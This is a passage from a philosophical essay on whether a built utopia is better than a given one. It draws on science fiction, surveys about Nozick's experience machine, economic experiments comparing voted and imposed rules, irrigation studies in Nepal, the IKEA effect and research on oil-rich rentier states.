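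Nearly everyone would reject this world, and could do so regardless of who made it, because the people of the town have lost their freedom and some have lost their minds. Humans also built the humanoids, though on another planet, so the story doesn't test whether making a world differs from receiving one.

If Williamson's humanoids helped only people who asked, never forbade anything and left everyone's brain alone, they would be close to the Minds of the Culture. A reader who hates the original humanoids but would happily live with these reformed ones was objecting to coercion. Someone who is still bothered that Underhill has nothing to do is objecting to uselessness. In a further version, which Williamson didn't write, the reformed humanoids could finish their work, teach the town to maintain it and go home. Underhill could then go back to selling machines, and any remaining regret would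 be that people hadn't made the improvements themselves.

Ted Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000) is a very short story in the form of an editorial in a scientific journal. It describes a world with "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth that made them far more intelligent. Their science has moved beyond human understanding, and the journal has received no report of original human research for twenty-five years. Human scientists now interpret metahuman publications and take apart metahuman inventions to see how they work. Metahuman science has brought many benefits, and nobody forbids humans to do original research, but they have stopped because they could not add anything.

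This is the life Morrison offered Wald, in which scholars study a superior civilization's work for generations, and Chiang makes it seem both respectable and sad. Of all these stories, it comes closest to isolating authorship, because the humans keep their freedom and gain the results, losing only their part in producing them. But it also includes the humiliation of being less intelligent. We could remove this by replacing the metahumans with people of ordinary intelligence who started their science a thousand years earlier and have already published everything a human could discover. If a researcher would be just as sad in that case, she is grieving for the lost work, since she would have no reason to feel inferior.

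The parents in the story have another loss, because they can't understand their own children, and this may explain some of the story's sadness. The humans have lost future research, so the story leaves open whether it matters who built the hospitals they already have.

The editorial ends by telling its readers not to feel intimidated, since humans no cleverer than they are invented the technology that made metahumans possible. If humanity includes the metahumans, who are its children, then it is still making all the discoveries, and only the unenhanced humans have stopped. The editorial also expresses hope that human researchers will find a therapy to raise adults gradually to the metahumans' level, which the metahumans might never think to look for. People would need that discovery, and it is almost exactly what Yudkowsky wanted for the citizens of the Culture.

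## Survey experiments on the experience machine

Philosophers have surveyed people about Nozick's experience machine, the best-known case. The share who choose the machine ranges from about one in ten to nearly nine in ten, depending on how the researcher describes it. Nobody has counted readers' reactions to the stories by Banks and Chiang, so reactions to the visitor and the second planet may vary as well.

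Surveys can check two steps of the argument from the experience machine. The first is that people who set aside their duties to others still overwhelmingly prefer reality. The second is that the best explanation for this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the argument in roughly this form and listed experiments that count against each step. The argument also needs a third step, from what matters to people to what is valuable, which no survey can check. Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this step as another inference to the best explanation.

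### People who are already inside

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing Nozick's question and asking people who are already on the machine whether they would get off. Felipe De Brigard tried this on American undergraduates and published the results in 2010. In his story, as the Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program and offers to unplug you. De Brigard gave each of several versions to 24 students. When real life meant a maximum security prison, only three students (13 per cent) wanted to leave the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did, and when he didn't describe it, 54 per cent did. In a further version he added that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent stayed.

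De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been living, whether it is real or virtual. The Monaco version is his best evidence. People who care most about reality and people who care most about pleasure should both leave for Monaco, yet half the students stayed. But there were only 24 students, so that figure could easily be off by 20 points.

Status quo bias is an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are, but staying in the machine is not always inappropriate. According to *a response to experience machine* (2022), a blog post that reproduces part of De Brigard's wording, his reversal removes the worry about abandoning people in the real world but creates the opposite worry, because a student who leaves loses everyone she thinks she knows. Basil Smith made this criticism in 2011, and 71 per cent chose to stay in his own version, which stressed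 that people would have to start again in reality. De Brigard's wording also described past unpleasantness as a preface to greater pleasure, so some students may have stayed for the pleasure to come.

### Why people refuse the original machine

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked first-year marketing and philosophy students Nozick's own question, which De Brigard hadn't asked, and 66 of 79 (84 per cent) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine didn't accept something the story stipulates and worried, for example, that the machine might break down. Another 9 per cent disliked having to come out every two years. Weijers classed 10 per cent as imagining things that weren't in the story, including students who found the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi objects that the machine's artificiality was one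 of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

About 22 students doubted the stipulations, and 44 of the other 57 (77 per cent) preferred reality. Even if all 22 would have plugged in once they trusted the machine, 56 per cent of the whole group would still have preferred reality. So disbelief probably accounts for some of the majority but not all of it. Weijers concedes that people may also invent reasons for a choice whose real cause they can't see.

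Weijers then tried to remove the distortions one at a time. His last version concerns a stranger named Boris, who learns that he has been switched back and forth between reality and a machine, spending half his life in each. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one of the two for the rest of his life, and the reader says what would be best for him, ignoring his family and assuming that the machine works perfectly. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, split the total shift of about 40 points among the three changes:

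| Version | Change from the version above | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | | 16% |
| Yourself | Fewer irrelevant factors | About 32% |
| A stranger | The reader judges for Boris | About 44% |
| A stranger with no status quo | Boris has already spent half his life in a machine | About 55% |

Choosing for a stranger may reduce bias, but someone who would give up pleasure for reality in her own life might feel she has no right to recommend the same sacrifice to Boris. Also, 55 per cent of about 80 students is not statistically different from an even split. Weijers concluded only that his cleaned-up story gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

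In Weijers's 2011 version of the Boris story, people on the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. In his 2012 version, their decisions only felt autonomous, and about 55 per cent chose it. We would expect a drop if people valued making their own choices, but this one is small enough to be chance.

### Company, pills and philosophers

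To find out how much of the reluctance is about other people, Weijers gave a new version to 140 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each machine served one user, who would meet only simulated people, and 42 per cent accepted a permanent place. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all entered their own machines and would have no further contact with them, and 68 per cent accepted. Weijers concluded that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But his figures measure how many people choose reality, not how much they value it. They do suggest that many people refused the original machine because they didn't want to leave somebody.

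Weijers also found that people who chose to plug in tended to be more interested in virtual reality, more depressed during the previous week and less comfortable with disagreement. He warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported a similar shift after they replaced the machine with a pill. In their short version of Nozick's story, 29 per cent accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. Buscicchi thinks the pill raises a different question, because it makes people feel wonderful without giving them a false picture of the world. Someone who takes it still sees her real friends, and the only drawback is that her feelings no longer fit what happens to her. People also take pills every day, while nobody has ever used a machine like Nozick's. The experiment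 doesn't show whether more people accepted the pill because it is familiar or because it keeps them in touch with the world.

Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers judge the experience machine more consistently than laypeople by giving both groups several versions of the story. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople gave reasons that ignored the story's stipulations or added to them. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," though the story had set such duties aside. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 77 per cent of professional philosophers said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, against 13 per cent for entering. However, most philosophers learned as students that the machine refutes hedonism, and Buscicchi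 suspects that the textbooks have biased them.

Hedonists have used such results to argue that no widespread intuition against their view exists, as Stevenson explains in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (2018). De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), the most recent statement of the case, contains no new experiment. He names risk aversion alongside status quo bias, and points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there.

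### Two lives that feel the same

Defenders of Nozick's conclusion reply that these studies ask people to weigh pleasure against reality. Boris gets far more pleasure on the machine, so someone who values both could still send him there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, thinks many people value both, and points to De Brigard's students, who were much more willing to leave the machine for a life in Monaco than for one in prison. Rowland also notes that De Brigard's reversal makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing it.

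Eden Lin's 2016 redesign of the thought experiment asks us to compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one lived in reality and the other on a machine. If only experiences matter, the lives are equally good for the people who live them. Nobody has to imagine trading one life for the other by plugging in or leaving, so status quo bias has no obvious way to affect the answer. Roger Crisp had used a similar pair of lives in 2006.

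Rowland tested this idea with 81 people on Mechanical Turk. He rewrote the Boris story so that both lives would be equally long and happy, and 73 of the 81 said Boris should choose the real one. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. But Rowland offered no box for "it makes no difference", the answer a hedonist would give. He replies that only one of the 73 expressed that view in explaining their choice, and that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the boxes.

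Indifferent people might not split evenly, because of what Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. Hardly anyone should be certain that only pleasure counts. If two lives feel the same, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure, so a person who thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that reality has value should choose it. Almost all nearly convinced hedonists would therefore send Boris back to reality. Nozick's original question avoids this problem because people who refuse his machine give up pleasure.

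The freebie problem affects choices more than judgments, however. A nearly convinced hedonist who has to choose should choose the real life, but she should judge that it probably isn't better. Rowland asked what Boris should choose, while Lin asks which life is better. A survey that asked Lin's question and included "equally good" among the answers would avoid most of the problem.

Another reply to Lin still applies after the change of question. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think we prefer the real life because the person living it does some good in the world, and that we then mistake our admiration for a judgment that the life is better for her.

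### Which faults carry over to the two planets

Nobody on the second planet leaves their family or loses contact with reality, so neither of those reasons for refusing the machine applies there. Philosophers also have no textbook verdict on the two planets to repeat. The moral worry here is about hunger rather than family duties, and it favours the gift, because twenty generations would go hungry if the people of a poor planet had to build everything themselves.

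Disbelief is also a problem for the two-planet story, and may be a worse one. Weijers's students only had to trust a machine, but a reader of this story has to trust a powerful stranger, after years of novels and films in which such strangers lie. People who dislike risk will want to avoid the visitor however firmly they are told it is trustworthy. Admiration is a problem too, because we can admire the strikers and engineers of the first planet without thinking that their great-grandchildren live in a better society.

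The strength of status quo bias depends on the question. Everyone who answers comes from a world that people improved slowly and painfully, so the first planet is the familiar one. The bias will probably be strong if a survey asks whether Earth should accept the visitor's offer. It should be weaker if readers compare two distant planets, although they may still sympathize with the people whose history resembles their own.

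The freebie problem applies fully here. The story makes the planets equal in health, wealth, freedom and peace, so readers give up nothing by choosing self-authorship, and any reader who isn't certain that it is worthless should pick the first planet. We would therefore learn very little from a large majority for the first planet unless people were also willing to give something up for it.

Löhr's results bear on how far to trust the preferences of philosophers as well as those of the public. If philosophical training doesn't make people much better at accepting the stipulations of a thought experiment, it gives us little extra reason to trust the preferences of Kant or James.

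### Would we undo a gift in order to earn it?

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a method for detecting status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would be bad overall. We ask whether lowering it would also be bad. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is about the best one, and they should give a reason, such as that evolution has already tuned the level or that change is costly or risky. If they can't, we should suspect that they favour the present level simply because it exists.

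We can apply the test to someone who thinks a poor planet should refuse the visitor's gift. Suppose we live on the second planet, fifty years after the visitor left. Should we destroy the power stations, the medicines and the knowledge behind them, and start again from hunger so that our descendants can build it all themselves? Nearly everyone would say no, including most people who would refuse the gift. Those people then have to explain why it would be right to decline the gift but wrong to undo it.

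People who would refuse the gift can't object to undoing it just because that would kill people, since refusing it does too. They could say that taking medicine away from people who have it is worse than not accepting it in the first place, which is a respectable moral view but doesn't concern self-authorship. A better reply is that undoing the gift would not produce what they value. Someone can value building a hospital to treat the sick without valuing the cruel game of wrecking one in order to rebuild it.

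The test therefore challenges people who would refuse the gift, but not people who think it is worth accepting even though something would still be missing. The second group would accept the gift and then keep it, which is consistent.

We can test the milder view by changing what people discover about their history while leaving their world as it is. Suppose historians on Earth prove that a visitor secretly gave us our medicine and our laws. Then suppose we live on the second planet, and historians prove that our ancestors did the work and the visitor was a myth. A person attached to the status quo should find both discoveries unwelcome, since each upsets a familiar history. If the first would disappoint her and the second would please her, attachment to the status quo can't explain the difference. Pride still could, since each discovery changes what people can boast about.

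Bostrom and Ord also described a double reversal test, which we can adapt to gifts. Suppose the first planet is halfway through its four hundred years when the climate cools and the harvests begin to fail. The visitor offers lamps that will keep the harvests at their present size, and most readers would let people take them. A century later the climate recovers, and if the lamps stay on, the harvests will double. If people may keep the lamps on, they end up with a large improvement that somebody gave them. A reader who allows this but would have refused the same improvement before the climate cooled has to explain what the cold century changed. This test is also imperfect, because leaving the lamps on takes no effort and some people may choose it out of inertia.

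### A survey at the scale of humanity

No published survey seems to have asked people to compare a built utopia with a given one. Inglis came closest in 2021, with a machine that gives every sentient being constant pleasure, like an endless heroin high, without a virtual world. She asked students at a Chinese university whether this would be a good future that we should want to achieve, and 5.3 per cent said yes. Her study shows that people will answer questions about everyone's future, but it does not address who should make that future. Buscicchi adds that imagining everybody on the machine may prompt moral judgments, and that some people may find the machine boring or disgusting.

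The most useful survey would describe two distant planets whose people govern themselves and are equally healthy, rich and safe. On one planet, the inhabitants brought this about themselves. On the other, the cause would be a visitor in one version of the survey and a long run of luck with climate, soil and disease in another. In both versions, life on the two planets would improve at the same pace for four hundred years, so that both had gone through the same amount of hunger. A visitor who helps that slowly may look cruel, which is one reason to include the version with luck.

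Each reader would first say which society is better, with "equally good" as a possible answer. To measure how strongly a reader prefers the built planet, the researchers would then say that people on the given planet live a month longer, then a year, then five years, until the reader switches. This deals with the freebie problem, because a reader who still chooses the built planet when its people live a year less is giving something up for self-authorship. Readers would also estimate each society's chance of lasting another century, so that researchers could check whether people who think both equally safe still prefer the built planet.

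The experiment would randomly vary three features: whether the improvement came from a visitor or from luck, whether the inhabitants know their true history, and which of the two planets the reader imagines having been born on. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers need nearly 400 readers for each of the eight versions, or about 3,100 in all. They should recruit in several countries, including former colonies, where outside help has a different history.

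If most readers favoured whichever planet they imagined as home, the most likely explanation would be status quo bias. If they preferred the built planet wherever they imagined being born but would switch for an extra month of life, they would either value self-authorship very little or only be hedging against the chance that it has value. The result hardest to reconcile with the indifference view would be readers giving up a year or more of life for the built planet, even when the other planet's utopia came from luck rather than from a visitor they might distrust, and even when they imagined having been born there.

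## Experiments and field studies on chosen and supplied arrangements

The effects view predicts that people will take better care of an arrangement they chose or built than of an identical one they were given. Laboratory and field studies can test this, but people who choose a rule may differ from people who wouldn't have chosen it. For example, a club that votes to fine latecomers probably had punctual members to begin with, so its good timekeeping is weak evidence that voting matters.

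### A vote that a computer could ignore

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem. They divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, a computer paired every student with another member of the group, and both anonymously chose whether to cooperate or defect. The students earned points, worth two cents each, according to the first two rows below. If the rules changed later, the third row replaced the second.

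| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 50 | 10 |
| **You defect, original rules** | 60 | 40 |
| **You defect, changed rules** | 48 | 40 |

The original rules create a prisoner's dilemma, in which a student earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, although two cooperators earn more than two defectors. Cooperation fell from 32 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the tenth.

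The students then voted on whether to change the rules, and 53 per cent supported the change. It amounted to a fine of 12 points for defecting against a cooperator, though the researchers never called it a fine. Under the new rules, a student who cooperates instead of defecting gains 2 points if her partner cooperates and loses 30 if her partner defects. The fine therefore helps only people who already trust each other enough to be about 94 per cent sure that their partners will cooperate.

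Next, the computer chose at random whether to count each group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. Every student learned whether the fine applied and whether the group's votes or the computer had decided this, and then played ten more rounds.

Because everyone had voted, even in groups whose votes the computer ignored, the researchers could compare students who had voted the same way and now faced the same payoffs. These students differed only in how their group had come to have the rule. In the first round after the vote, the following shares cooperated:

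| | Fine, by vote | Fine, by computer | No fine, by vote | No fine, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voted for the fine** | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| **Voted against it** | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| **Everyone** | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of choosing because students who wanted the fine cooperated more, and they made up about three-quarters of the students in groups that adopted it by vote, against half of those in groups where the computer imposed it. Comparing within a row is fairer. Supporters of the fine cooperated 24 points more often when they believed their group had chosen it. Opponents cooperated equally often either way, at least in that first round.

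Groups that voted for the fine cooperated 55 points more than groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attributed 4 of these points to differences in who was in the two sets of groups, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group's having chosen it. To find the effect of the fine itself, they looked at how much it raised cooperation when the computer imposed it, separately for supporters and opponents, and averaged the two in the proportions found in groups that had voted for it. (The rates they print give 35 and 15, a difference too small to matter.)

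A student whose group votes for the fine can also infer that her partners probably wanted it. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers ran new sessions in 2009 in which the computer usually imposed the fine, but told some students that at least two of the four members had voted for it. Supporters who knew this cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time, still well short of 82 per cent. The researchers estimated that this information accounted for about a fifth of the effect. That seems reasonable, though the estimate compares students from two sets of sessions three years apart.

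The tied groups happen to resemble the secret gift. Six of the eighteen groups that got the fine "by vote" had split two against two, and the computer had broken the tie. The students knew only that the computer had considered their votes. Over the remaining rounds these groups cooperated 52 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in five groups that had also split evenly but knew that the computer had imposed the fine. Luck had decided the matter in both cases, so if the gap is real, the belief that the group had chosen explains it. But eleven groups are too few to establish it, and the difference was not reliably significant.

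The experiment does unusually well at separating the effect of choosing the fine from the effect of controlling it later, because none of the students could change it once the last ten rounds had begun. But the students only chose between two sets of payoffs that researchers had written, which makes them more like settlers who vote to invite the visitor than a people who drafted three constitutions. A given utopia could have the same benefit if its people had voted to accept it.

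### Weak laws and later attempts

Choosing a rule seems to matter most when the penalty for breaking it is too small to deter people. Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, studied this with groups of three students. Each student had 20 points to keep or put into a common pot, and every point in the pot paid half a point to each member. A student who put in all 20 therefore got back only 10 from her own contribution. A "law" required full contributions. The mild version fined anyone who broke it 4 points, so a student who kept everything still had 16. The severe version fined her 14 points, which left her with 6 and made contributing the better choice.

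When the experimenters imposed the laws, the severe one worked almost perfectly and the mild one made no significant difference. But when students adopted the mild law in a referendum, compliance rose sharply. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyran and Feld, 2002), an earlier version of the paper, reported that groups then provided the common good about three times as efficiently as groups with no law. Students who saw the law pass expected others to contribute, and people who expect this tend to contribute too. So at least some of the benefit of voting comes from what voters learn about each other, and a visitor might give them that information in another way, such as by publishing an honest poll.

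Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010), in *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?*, let groups decide whether their members could reward or punish one another. Groups that chose one of these powers cooperated more than groups on which the experimenters had imposed the same one. Most groups preferred rewards, although punishment kept cooperation higher. An outsider who knew this might have given them the more effective power. Choosing for themselves would then leave groups better off only if the benefit of choosing outweighed the harm of a worse choice, and there is no general reason why it should.

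Later experiments have given mixed results. Two of the original researchers, Dal Bó and Foster, worried that people might behave differently because their votes had been ignored. With Kamei, in *The Democracy Effect* (2019), they devised a method that doesn't need votes from the people on whom a rule is imposed. It reweights the groups that chose a rule so that they have the same share of supporters as the whole population. Applied to the earlier data, it gave an effect of 13 points. They then asked 216 students at the University of York to add up sets of five two-digit numbers for twenty minutes, for either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on how to be paid, and the computer chose for others. After reweighting, students paid per answer averaged about 45 correct answers if their group had chosen that scheme and 41 if the computer had, a difference small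 enough to be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that choosing matters only when people's earnings depend on one another, as they did in the cooperation game but not in the arithmetic task. If so, the benefit of choosing comes largely from confidence that others will do their part. A society that built its own hospitals might be more willing to pay taxes for them, though its people would not necessarily work harder in them.

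Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, reviewed the experiments on cooperation and concluded that the benefit of choosing "cannot be considered a stylized fact", meaning a regularity economists can take for granted. They cite about two dozen papers that found a benefit and sixteen with mixed, null or negative results. In a repetition of Tyran and Feld's experiment in China, students cooperated more when the experimenters imposed the law than when the students voted for it. Fatas, Restrepo-Plaza and Banuri (2024), in *A simple twist of fate*, found that people contributed about as much with democracy as without it, though policymakers shared out the proceeds better when they faced a vote.

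Some of the null results average out opposite reactions. Gallier (2017), in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, studied a contribution rule with a weak penalty. According to Markussen and Tyran, voting raised compliance among those who had supported the rule and lowered it about equally among those who had been outvoted. This makes it hard to say that "the people" benefit from having chosen. The employers on the first planet who fought shorter hours may obey the law more grudgingly than if a visitor had made it.

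Schories (2022), in *The Influence of Indirect Democracy and Leadership Choice on Cooperation*, repeated the Brown design with a representative who chose the rule for the group. When the group had elected the representative, 78 per cent of the rise in cooperation came from the democratic choice itself and not from the new payoffs or from who was in the group. A representative whom the computer picked at random produced no such benefit. People may therefore treat a decision as their own even when a representative they elected made it, which is encouraging for the view that a whole nation can build its own utopia.

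But size and time both seem to weaken the effect. Markussen and Tyran report an experiment in which the effect was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. Nobody knows whether it survives in a nation of millions, where the evidence on laws transplanted between countries is much harder to interpret. Experimenters have also passed a rule on to a second set of players, who learned how the first set had got it but not how well the first set had cooperated. The second set cooperated no more under a rule the first set had voted in than under one imposed by chance, but they cooperated less if the first set had voted the rule down. These later players are the closest laboratory equivalent to the child born on the first planet after the last treaty. The result suggests that the benefit of choosing may belong mostly to the people who chose, at least when their successors know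 about the choice only from a sentence on a screen.

### Farmers' canals and the government's canals

Irrigation systems last longer than a laboratory session, and people's harvests depend on them. In *The Performance of Self-Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1994), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, with Wai Fung Lam and Myungsuk Lee, compared systems that farmers had built and run themselves, some for generations, with systems that government agencies had built and run, often with foreign money and modern engineering. Their records covered more than a hundred systems, and Lam's book *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998) used about 150, most of them run by farmers.

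The farmers' systems did better on average on every measure the researchers compared. They were in better repair, delivered water more reliably to fields at the far end of the canal, and produced more crops. Many had crude dams of stones and branches that floods washed away every year, while the agencies' systems had concrete ones.

The crude dams may even have helped. Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner argued in 1993 that farmers near the head of a canal can take as much water as they like, unless they need something from the farmers at the tail. If the dam has to be rebuilt after every monsoon, they need the tail farmers' labour, and the tail farmers can ask for a fair share of water in return. A permanent dam removes that need, and in the Nepalese records, systems with permanent dams tended to have a wider gap in water supply between head and tail.

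So a well-made gift can do harm by making people need one another less, even if nobody resents it and nothing breaks. A visitor could foresee this and guarantee the tail-enders' share in some other way, but it would have to understand the village's bargains as well as its irrigation system. The irrigation evidence supports the effects view most strongly here, because it identifies how the damage happens.

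The averages are weaker evidence because nobody assigned canals to farmers or agencies at random. Farmers tend to build where a stream is easy to divert and a few dozen families can agree, while agencies often take on larger schemes that villages could not manage. Lam allowed for differences in size and terrain, and the farmers' systems still did better, but he could not allow for other differences, such as how well neighbours got on before there was a canal. Survival also biases the comparison. If a village tried to build a canal and failed, researchers would find no canal to count, whereas an agency can keep a bad one going for decades out of its budget.

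The comparison also changes who runs the canal along with who built it. Farmers on the older systems inherited them from their great-grandparents, but unlike farmers on agency systems, they meet, set the rules, choose the guards and fine the cheats. All of this is control over a canal after it is built. Dal Bó and colleagues cite a study by Pranab Bardhan, who surveyed 48 irrigation communities in South India and found that farmers were less likely to break rules they had made themselves. Farmers could make their own rules whoever had built the canal. To isolate the effect of who built it, we would need systems that an agency built well and then handed over completely. Governments in many countries have tried something like this, with mixed results, but they have often handed over the repair bills without secure rights to the water.

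Benjamin Olken made a cleaner comparison in Indonesia, where he randomly assigned 49 villages to choose a public works project either in a meeting, usually dominated by local leaders, or by a direct vote. He reported in 2010 that the two methods led to much the same kinds of project, but villagers who had voted were considerably more satisfied. The experiment comes close to comparing similar roads and wells chosen in different ways. However, voting didn't make the villagers the builders, and their greater satisfaction doesn't show that they took better care of what was built.

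### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

People also value objects more if they assembled them. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely gave some participants a plain IKEA storage box to assemble and gave others the same box ready-made. The builders offered an average of 78 cents to keep their box, and the others offered 48. In another experiment, people who folded paper cranes and frogs offered about 23 cents for their own, while other people offered 5 cents for the same animals. The folders' offers were close to the 27 cents that outsiders offered for origami by experts.

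The effect depended on people finishing the object and leaving it intact. People who had to stop before finishing a box offered much less for it than people who finished, and people who built something from Lego and then took it apart didn't value it more highly. Other researchers have since reproduced the basic result with different products.

Folding a paper frog for a few minutes can make people overrate it, so four hundred years of work could make a civilization overrate its constitution. The first planet's citizens might sincerely call their courts the best in the galaxy when the second planet's are just as good. We should therefore give less weight to what a people says about the quality of its own work, and perhaps also to what James and Wald said about the worth of human striving, since they were human themselves.

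A higher price need not be a mistake, though. A father might keep his daughter's drawing because she made it and throw away a stranger's, knowing that the stranger's is better. If the folders were like him, they would know that nobody else would want their frogs. But they expected other people to share their opinion, so at least part of what the experiment found was a misjudgment of the frogs. An experimenter could separate misjudgment from attachment by asking each folder what her frog is worth to her and what a stranger would pay for it. Any gap between her answers would be a better measure of how much she values having made it.

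The effect gives less reason to doubt a reader who prefers the first planet. She didn't build it, and the two societies are equally good by stipulation, so she has nothing of her own to overrate, though she may share the builders' pride.

The IKEA box raises a different problem for people who value self-authorship. IKEA designed it, cut the panels and wrote the instructions, and the participants became attached to it by following them. A visitor who left crates of parts and a good manual would probably produce the same attachment in an afternoon, and that attachment might lead people to maintain the power stations better. If authorship is useful because it produces pride and care, people need only a modest part in the work to get them.

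None of these measurements could detect final value. Students under Tyran and Feld's severe law contributed almost everything even though the experimenters had imposed it, so a vote could have added almost nothing to contributions. Those contributions can't show whether the students still lacked something by not having chosen the law.

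## Rentier states and other unearned income

Whole countries have lived on wealth that few of their people worked for. The economist Alfred Marshall described rent as "the income derived from the gift of nature", and a country with a great deal of oil has received a large gift of this kind. Political scientists have argued for half a century about how such income affects the people who live on it.

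### How a state can do without taxpayers

In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a book they edited in 1987. In his chapter, *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi added that only a few people produce the rent, while everyone else distributes or spends it, and that the government is its main recipient. He insisted that the rent must come from abroad. Landlords who live on rent from their own country's farmers need those farmers to be productive, but foreign customers can support a country that produces little else.

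The Arab oil states fitted this description. According to Beblawi, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their governments' revenue, and no more than 3 per cent of their workers produced or distributed it. Rulers gave much of the money away. In the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from notable families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Most citizens who wanted a government job got one, and Beblawi wrote that civil servants usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Foreigners who wanted to practise a trade needed a local sponsor, who lent them his name for a share of the proceeds. When the Kuwaiti government allotted every citizen shares in new companies, people who didn't want the shares sold their right to buy them, along with their citizenship certificates as proof.

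Beblawi concluded that citizens who pay virtually no taxes demand much less say in government. Luciani similarly distinguished "allocative" states, which hand out income from elsewhere, from "productive" ones. Beblawi also concluded that rent causes "a break in the work-reward causation", so that people come to see income as a matter of luck or position. A country could have either problem without the other, since hardworking citizens may still have an autocrat who doesn't need their taxes, and voters who do very little work could go on holding free elections. In a utopia that people are given, the claim about taxes bears on whether they would stay in charge, and the claim about work on whether they would still have reasons to make an effort.

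### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the political claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He included states outside the Middle East because nearly every Middle Eastern government had been authoritarian since independence, which made it hard to separate the effect of oil from that of religion or colonial history. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and tried to predict the score from its fuel exports, its other mineral exports, its income per head, the Muslim share of its population, whether it belonged to the OECD, and its own score five years earlier. States that relied more on fuel exports had lower scores. In Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46 per cent of national income in the mid-1990s, his estimate implies a score about 1.6 points lower than that of a similar state without fuel exports. Other minerals had an effect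 of roughly the same size.

Ross found some support for three explanations, which could all be true at once. Rulers may use oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and prevent independent groups from forming. They may spend it on soldiers and police. Or oil wealth may fail to bring the education and specialized jobs that help people elsewhere to organize. These explanations have different implications for a utopia that humanity is given. If oil money pays for repression, citizens may want democracy as much as anyone and be unable to get it, so their lack of democracy would not be evidence that unearned wealth makes people passive.

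Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a reliable effect when he compared each country only with itself over time, a method known as fixed effects. Some other lasting feature of the oil countries could therefore explain why they were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined this in 2011 with data going back to 1800 and found no evidence of a resource curse. They judged that, of 53 states that relied on natural resources, 45 had benefited or been unaffected and eight might have suffered.

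Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry. From about 1980, oil states became democratic at less than half the rate of other states, and the effect appears even when each country is compared only with itself. Andersen and Ross attributed the change to nationalization, which makes sense because the theory was always about money in the hands of governments. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had counted oil states that became more democratic as evidence against the curse, without noticing that states without oil had moved further. Choosing a dividing year after seeing the data can produce a break by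 luck, but Andersen and Ross got similar results with any dividing year from 1982 to 1990.

In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross blamed the size, source, instability and secrecy of oil revenues. If he is right, democracy should recover when the oil runs down. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Because democracy also spread in many other places during this period, their gain relative to the general trend is a better measure. It was about 9 points on a 100-point scale after fifteen years. Government revenue fell and protests for democracy became more common. The countries still remained much less democratic than countries without oil, and the researchers were cautious about inferring a cause.

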